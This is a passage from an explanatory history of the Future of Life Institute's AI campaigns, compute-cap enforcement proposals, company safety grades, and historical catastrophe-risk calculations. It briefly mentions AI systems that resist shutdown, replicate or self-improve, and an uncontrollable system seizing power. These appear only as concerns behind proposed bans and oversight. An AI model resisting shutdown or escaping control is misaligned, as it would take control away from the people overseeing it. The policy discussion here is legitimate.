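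The institute's competition probably mattered most for the people it brought in early. In June 2016 Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which introduced many machine-learning researchers to the subject. It covered some of the same topics as the 2015 agenda, with a cleaning robot as its running example, but was written for people who trained neural networks. Two of the co-authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had won grants in the competition, which Amodei had helped to judge.

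## Later letters and campaigns, from research principles to a ban on superintelligence

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute asked for more research, which few people oppose. Over the next eleven years it asked for principles, then a pause, then a ban on superintelligence. The number of signatures grew from thousands to more than a hundred thousand, but the heads of the leading AI companies stopped signing.

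### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

The institute held its second big conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 people from AI, economics, law, ethics and philosophy attended. Beforehand, the organisers had condensed the recommendations of existing reports on AI and society into a list, which participants criticised in a survey. At the conference, small groups rewrote the items and everyone voted on the results. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

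Such a rule removes almost anything controversial. The principles mention catastrophic and existential risks, which the 2015 letter had avoided, but they don't rule out building even the most dangerous systems. Under the principles, an AI that rapidly improves or copies itself should face strict safety and control measures, and superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity.

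The signatories included 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics and 3,923 other people. Among them were Hawking, Musk, LeCun, Sutskever, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, and they may have influenced the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a year later. Their effect on the laboratories is harder to find. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but Musk, Sutskever and Amodei, who had all helped to build OpenAI, have since founded companies that compete with it.

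### The six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

Unlike the Asilomar principles, this demand was one that a company could plainly obey or disobey, but outsiders would have struggled to check whether it had complied. OpenAI had not revealed how much computation went into GPT-4, so nobody else could say exactly which systems were more powerful than it. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for a system's power, an idea that Aguirre later developed.

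More than 30,000 people signed, according to Dawn. They included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Musk and several physicists, among them John Hopfield, who had invented an early kind of neural network. At first, pranksters added fake signatures, including one for China's president, Xi Jinping, and LeCun had to deny that he had signed. The Future of Life Institute now checks every signatory's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review each entry. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration.

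No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on it. Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore the warning. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month, and he later launched it.

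The letter probably had more influence on governments, though ChatGPT had already alarmed them. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, invited the institute to advise a group of senators on regulation. The institute also helped persuade the European Union to cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 in its AI Act, but it had begun that campaign before the letter.

The sharpest criticism came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models the letter had cited in its support. Replying through the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, which Gebru founded, they argued that AI does harm now because companies exploit workers, take people's data and flood the internet with synthetic text and images. They thought that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible.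 Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

They were right that a pause on larger models would not have helped people already being harmed by existing systems. But rules about data and labour would not stop anyone from losing control of a more capable system, so the argument was mostly about which problem deserved attention first. The institute took up some of its critics' concerns. That October it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter about both present harms and emerging threats, and its 2026 declaration deals at length with children, privacy and honest labelling. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a critic of warnings about extinction, endorsed the declaration.

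Other critics accused the signatories of hype, because the letter described language models as becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". That was a fair complaint about GPT-4, which often failed at simple reasoning, but it is much weaker now that AI systems prove famous theorems. The objection that nobody could enforce a pause has held up better. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little, because solving alignment might take decades.

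### A prohibition without a date

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports it. Unlike the pause letter, the statement specifies neither a length of time nor a benchmark, and it does not say who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

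Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His comment appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), which has since been re-dated. Journalists mostly called the proposal a ban, as in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and so did the institute in a newsletter headline. Russell had a point, since the conditions could in principle be met at any time. But nobody knows how to meet the first one, so in practice the proposal would be a ban of unknown length.

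The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. The statement sets the threshold at essentially all cognitive tasks, whereas the press release sets it at "most" of them. A regulator using the second definition might have to act years earlier than one using the first.

The Future of Life Institute had collected almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month, according to its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and 134,015 by mid-2026. Nearly half came in about the first ten days. The signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Wilczek and the cosmologist John Mather, as well as the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the people who run those companies did not.

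Tegmark overstated the public's support when he announced that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, only 5 per cent of respondents favoured the current unregulated development, and he seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent. A smaller majority, 64 per cent, thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

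### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute next tried to turn signatories into a political coalition. It brought technologists, ethicists, policymakers and religious leaders together in New Orleans, where the group ratified a text that participants had drafted at earlier workshops. The institute announced the result on 4 March 2026 in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

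*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. One repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and another states that developers must not design systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 participants at Asilomar had wanted only strict controls on self-improving systems, not a ban. Most of the other principles have little to do with extinction. They oppose monopolies, addictive chatbots and legal personhood for AI, and call for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

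Support for such a long list is hard to interpret. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, backed the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement about workers' rights. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed even though he had set up a team at Microsoft in 2025 to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may think his version would meet the conditions, in which case he and Bengio signed the same sentence with different expectations.

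By December 2026 the declaration listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The institute asks endorsers to use an institutional email address where possible, so that it can check who they are. The campaign group Ekō separately gathers signatures from the general public. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) requires only a name, an email address and a country to sign. By September the total had reportedly passed one million. This is good evidence that the declaration reached many people, but not that a million people had considered all 33 principles.

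In the accompanying poll of 1,004 likely voters, 80 per cent chose human control with strong oversight, and 10 per cent chose fast, lightly regulated development. The question paired an attractive option with an unattractive one and left out costs, such as slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House emphasise those costs, and Dawn reported that they dismissed the institute's work as "doomerism". Aguirre answers that no country would gain by winning the race, because an uncontrollable system would take power from whoever built it.

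Five days after the launch, the institute announced the first official result. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures may protect some children, but they do not slow work on superintelligence.

### Aguirre's plan for enforcing a prohibition

Neither the statement nor the declaration explains how governments would enforce a ban. Aguirre had proposed a method seven months before the statement, in *Keep the Future Human*. He would prohibit AGI, which he defines as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, until someone can guarantee that such systems are secure. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, under rules that depend on the risk. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly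 capable but narrow, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but waits for instructions has little autonomy.

Autonomy and generality are hard to measure, so Aguirre wants the strictest limits to apply to computation, which can be counted. Training a leading model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. He proposes a cap on the total computation used to train a network, which is meant to limit how capable the system becomes. A second cap, on the rate at which a finished system can compute, is meant to limit how much faster it can work than its supervisors. He illustrates this speed gap by asking readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do.

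He would also require companies and governments to keep standardised accounts of computation. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Those who built weaker or more specialised systems could escape that liability, which would give companies a financial reason to prefer Tool AI.

Enforcement would rely on a short supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Each chip could carry a secret cryptographic key and work only while a regulator kept renewing its licence. The regulator could also locate a chip by timing its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away.

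Aguirre's rules for counting computation also prevent a developer who trains a small model on the output of a large one from reporting only the small model's computation. The total must include every earlier computation that could have affected the result, including the work of other AI systems, back to the point where a person made a significant change.

He admits the plan has weaknesses. As chips get faster, a fixed cap would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually to single machines. Better algorithms might force governments to lower the cap, or might make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

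### Would a cap on computation still work?

The last of those worries became pressing in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and often far fewer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included some models that had advanced the frontier. A cap at or above 10²⁶ would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude models. Most would also fall outside the definition of a "frontier model" in California's 2025 AI safety law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

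*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was bad news for almost every proposed treaty that relies on monitoring computation. Another user replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. The figure includes the later stages of training, but it may not include the computation older models used to generate training data. Under Aguirre's counting rules, the totals could be considerably higher.

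Yudkowsky's institute has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The threshold for the ban is one hundredth of a 10²⁶ cap. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

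Even that limit would weaken quickly if algorithms kept improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Such restrictions would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would have to police what researchers study and publish. Aguirre had recommended his plan partly because it would affect only a few large companies.

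Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that it would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each laboratory set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss, so a limit on loss would cover improvements that a cap on computation misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could make a model much more capable without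 getting closer to the limit. Pachocki's condition resembles the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, except that each company would judge its own readiness.

### Grading the companies

While the Future of Life Institute campaigned for legal limits, it also tried to embarrass companies into behaving better. For the fourth edition of its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Institute staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The experts chose how to weigh the indicators within each area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

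The scores below run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.64 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.10 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 1.76 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.06 | 1.32 | F |
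| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.62 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | – | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | – | 0.33 | F |

Most scores rose slightly in a year, but the indicators and the panel had also changed, so small differences mean little. The index favors companies that disclose more, because outsiders cannot tell a company that does nothing from one that does good work without publicizing it. For example, the experts could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft. One of the 37 indicators measures whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another measures whether it endorsed the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Russell, one of the seven judges, had signed that statement. These are reasons to read the evidence behind the grades, though they do not make the grades wrong.

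The most important finding, which does not depend on the grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this and quoted Tegmark as saying that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Hassabis said he would support one. All three set the condition that their rivals also stop, under terms that everyone could verify.

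In November 2026 Anthropic acted alone to delay its next model. Amodei put off the model's initial training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). He also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. This is closer to the pause demanded in 2023 than anything the company did at the time, but the delay is much shorter, and nothing suggests that the institute's letters caused it.

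Amodei still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on how people build and govern AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland, a forecaster, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research now and use the time to negotiate with China.

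### Money and elections

The institute can afford all this because Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, mostly in a token called Shiba Inu. That was more than 60 times what Musk had pledged in 2015. The institute soon announced a $25 million grant programme funded by the gift.

When the pause letter came out, press reports described the institute as mainly funded by Musk's foundation, and critics suspected that he wanted to slow his competitors. By then Buterin had given much more than Musk's foundation, and the institute's panel has since given Musk's company xAI a failing grade, so there is little sign that Musk controls the institute. The institute describes Buterin's donation as unconditional. It is harder to say who can hold the institute to account, since it has no voters or customers and, with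 so much money, less need to please other donors.

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo revealed that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that the institute learned of the newspaper's positions only during checks some months later, and then immediately withdrew the offer.

The institute now spends heavily on American politics. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It said it chose these states because people there were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five also had Senate elections that November.

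In September, several heads of state abroad called for control of the most advanced models. The institute's policy director responded with a *Statement* (Brakel, 2026) urging immediate pressure on companies to limit AI systems that improve themselves. Leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination the same month. Aguirre welcomed this in another *Statement* (2026) but wanted practical measures.

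After the midterm elections, the institute's head of US policy said in another *Statement* (Kleinman, 2026) that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had backed candidates who promised to regulate AI and punished those who took Silicon Valley's money. He named no candidates and gave no figures. The winning candidates also had positions on prices, immigration and the war with Iran, so their wins do not show that AI decided any race or that the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

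## Calculating the odds of catastrophe, from the first bomb to AI

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, but does not specify how safe it must be. Tegmark wants companies to specify this with a number. He took the idea from physics, where people have calculated at least twice whether an experiment could destroy the world, for the atomic bomb and for large particle colliders.

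### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a bigger weapon, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make a heavy form of hydrogen fuse. He asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If so, each fusion would release energy that heated more nitrogen, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

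Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to discuss this with his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's holiday home. They concluded that they needed more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, 2023).

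The best-known version of the argument is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so the three compared those two rates for burning nitrogen. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Where the three were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger.

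1. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough to touch.
2. They assumed that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely.
3. The fragments would share this energy with nearby nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons.
4. The electrons would give off X-rays as they swerved past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy would escape.
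5. Dividing the rate of loss by the rate of gain gives a "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

The safety factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls to about 1.6 at its worst, a small margin for the survival of life on Earth. However, the margin gets that small only if the air reaches tens of billions of degrees or more, and a bomb heats it to a few million. The hot region would also have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the fragments would fly out of it before passing on their energy. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, estimates that the Trinity bomb fell short of heating such a volume by a factor of about a hundred million.

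Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still ended by allowing a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called further work "highly desirable". Wellerstein quotes the passage on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The Livermore weapons laboratory ran the problem again on its computers in 1975. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion with greatly exaggerated reaction rates, in which the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. Four years later two Livermore physicists calculated that igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the sea contains.

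The physicists were right that Trinity would not ignite the atmosphere, but it is harder to say how sure they should have been in July 1945. Bethe remembered being completely certain. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought it had when he saw the flash. Three months later, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because they had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein points out that Teller had a motive for saying so, since he wanted his hydrogen bomb to look safe by comparison.

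### The odds attributed to Compton

The probability that people often add to this story comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster as "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* instead gives a figure nine times as high, three in a million, and describes it as the limit below which Compton would let the project continue, not as odds he had calculated.

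Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's. The figure of one in three million could not have come from LA-602, which compares rates of heating and cooling. Its safety factor of 1.6 is not a probability. Compton may well have named a risk he was willing to accept, but there is no good evidence that anyone calculated the actual risk to be that figure.

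### Colliders and cosmic rays

The next calculations involved several of the physicists who later warned about AI. In 1982 Wilczek and a colleague discussed the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state. If so, a violent enough disturbance could start a bubble of more stable vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The next year, Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut asked whether a particle collider could start such a bubble.

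They answered with what physicists now call the cosmic-ray argument. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could trigger a catastrophe, they would have done so already.

Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, relied on this argument before it started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000. Wilczek and three colleagues wrote the safety report. Besides vacuum decay, they considered black holes and "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the Earth into the same kind of matter.

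The argument must be modified before it applies to strangelets. A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon would produce a strangelet moving so fast that it might pass straight through, whereas a collider collides beams head-on and could leave one nearly at rest. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how another group of physicists dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in deep space. Magnetic fields would slow the resulting strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. The group used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

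### The problem with having survived

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes a gap in this reasoning. People can only observe that their own planet has survived. If vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few surviving observers would still have billions of years without a catastrophe behind them, and might well conclude they were safe.

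Other planets provide evidence about the risk from strangelets and black holes. The planets from Mercury to Neptune are all intact, and most ways of destroying one of them would not have killed people on Earth. The risk of vacuum decay is harder to assess, because nobody could see a bubble coming at the speed of light. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

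Suppose catastrophes strike a region of space at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that the region survives for a time *t* is then e^(−*t*/τ). If τ were a billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to last 5 billion years as to last 9 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early, and the Earth would have formed unusually late. Tegmark and Bostrom used an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed to calculate, for different values of τ, how likely observers would be to live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They ruled out any τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence, so such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that nature triggers dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as a collider does. Dividing the catastrophe rate by a thousand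 gives a risk from colliders of at most one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that if a catastrophe can only strike a planet that already exists, a planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed. We would then learn nothing about the risk from when the Earth formed. He was right about asteroids, black holes and strangelets. But his objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained planets yet. Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument for vacuum decay.

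Kent's other points are harder to answer. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, natural collisions outnumber the collider's by only a factor of ten, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion. He also disputed that one in a trillion is "reassuringly small" when the loss would include everyone alive and all future generations.

None of these calculations carries over to AI. A collider reproduces collisions that have already happened many times in nature, with results that astronomers can check, but training neural networks has no natural precedent. Tegmark and Bostrom did include "a hostile space-colonizing robot race" among their catastrophes, but they meant robots built by another civilization. They wrote that their bounds do not in general apply to disasters that become possible only with new human technology.

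### When the calculation might be wrong

Ord and his colleagues asked what a very small calculated risk is worth when the calculation itself may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The actual probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

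In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a risk calculation contains a mistake. The strangelet calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3 per cent. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survivorship problem. Ord and his colleagues also cite the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose fallout did much to start the scientists' protests. Its designers were experts working on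 a dangerous experiment in a mature science, but they left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they had expected at most 8.

The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, because hardly anyone has a basis for estimating it. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be about two in a billion, barely above the report's figure. The formula does show that once the calculated risk is far below the chance of error, further effort to lower it is nearly useless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance that the argument behind such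 a figure is wrong is far higher than the figure itself.

Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings was more useful because it gave several arguments that would not all fail together. Tiny black holes should evaporate, as Hawking had predicted. If they do not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they are somehow both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

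### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, his name for the probability that humanity loses control of a very advanced AI. He said it was not enough for a company to say "we feel good about it". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives his own estimate as 90 per cent. He wants the companies to agree on a standard method, because matching results from several companies would put political pressure on all of them to act.

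Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, and explained there what he would want companies to estimate. He would model the process on the approval of medicines. A company would have to quantify the harms and benefits and submit the evidence to independent experts with no money at stake. For a very powerful system, it would also have to show that it could keep the system under control, and the regulator would withhold approval until it did. Tegmark's research group has also studied how well people might oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

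Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check specific things, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. Tegmark answered that the government still wants to know how many hours a plane flies, on average, before something fails. But engineers get that figure from tests and many flights, including some that went wrong. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and if Tegmark is right about the danger, nobody would survive long enough to compile one.

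Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Tegmark's figure is 9,000 times as high. They were estimating slightly different things, since people could lose control of an AI without dying out, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

The formula from the collider debate tends to lower a figure like Tegmark's. Suppose there is an even chance that his reasoning is flawed, and that the risk would then be only 10 per cent. The overall probability is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5), or 50 per cent. The reduction would make no practical difference to anyone who thinks even a 1 per cent risk is too much. It would matter a great deal if Ball's figure were closer to the truth.

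### What the bomb physicists knew

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski raised the main objection to a Compton constant before the constant was proposed, in a conference talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), which he published on his website Idle Words. He began with the story of the burning atmosphere. The Los Alamos physicists could trust their answer, he said, because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood". He contrasted this with AI, where much more basic questions are open. For example, he said we don't know how to find out whether the smartest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart.

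He slightly overstated how much the physicists knew. They had no measurements of the reaction that worried them most, but they could set an upper limit on the energy it would release, because two nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide, and they knew roughly how much energy each fusion could release. This limit meant that the details they didn't know mattered little. Nobody has found an equivalent limit for how capable an AI could become or how hard it might resist correction. Until someone does, a company required to report its Compton constant would mostly be reporting its opinion, and it would have an obvious incentive to favor a low estimate.

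Those who want more caution can agree that a company cannot calculate the risk, and argue that this is a reason for it not to go ahead. The physicist Percy Bridgman took this view in 1946, when the US Navy was about to set off an atomic bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a decision, so when people cannot wait for better evidence, they have to rely on rough expert judgement.

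This reply could rule out most new things, since nobody can calculate their risk. Ord and his colleagues considered whether their own argument would forbid someone to drop a pencil. They answered that a falling pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky. AI is different because there is at least a plausible account of how it could go wrong, and many of the people building it take that account seriously. That justifies putting the burden of proof on the developers, but it doesn't settle how much proof a regulator should demand. Ball fears that a strict standard would block systems that could safely advance medicine and mathematics. He also argues that researchers have to build large parts of a superintelligence, under tight constraints, to learn whether it is safe. The bomb physicists had an easier test, because they could measure nitrogen fusion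 in an accelerator without any risk of igniting the atmosphere.

The story still shapes how AI developers see their position. Commenting on the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project had feared it might ignite the atmosphere and "chose to run a test detonation anyways". He expected competition with China to push AI developers into similar gambles. His account is unfair to the physicists, because Bethe had worked through the problem three years before the test and convinced Teller, who had raised it.

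## Metaculus and the forecasting of AI timelines

Metaculus is a website that collects informed guesses about future events from many people and later compares them with what happened. These include guesses about when AGI will arrive, which nobody can calculate. Aguirre founded the site in November 2015 with Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist who was then his colleague at Santa Cruz, and Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher.

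According to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, the founders wanted to test whether pooling people's instincts could produce reliable predictions, which might also help scientists decide what to work on. Early users forecast whether 2016 would be the hottest year yet and when people would hail self-driving taxis. Laughlin had an unusually broad interest in prediction, from the next few milliseconds in financial trading to the distant future of the solar system.

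Metaculus is now a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. It sells forecasting tournaments, private versions of the site and the services of its best forecasters. It has also relied on grants, including more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Users don't bet money, though some tournaments pay prizes.

### From a question to a score

Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators choose which to publish. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because people could argue about the answer forever. A good question includes resolution criteria, which are rules for settling the answer and work much like a contract. Only the site's administrators can apply these rules. If the facts stay unclear, they resolve the question as "ambiguous" and nobody gets a score.

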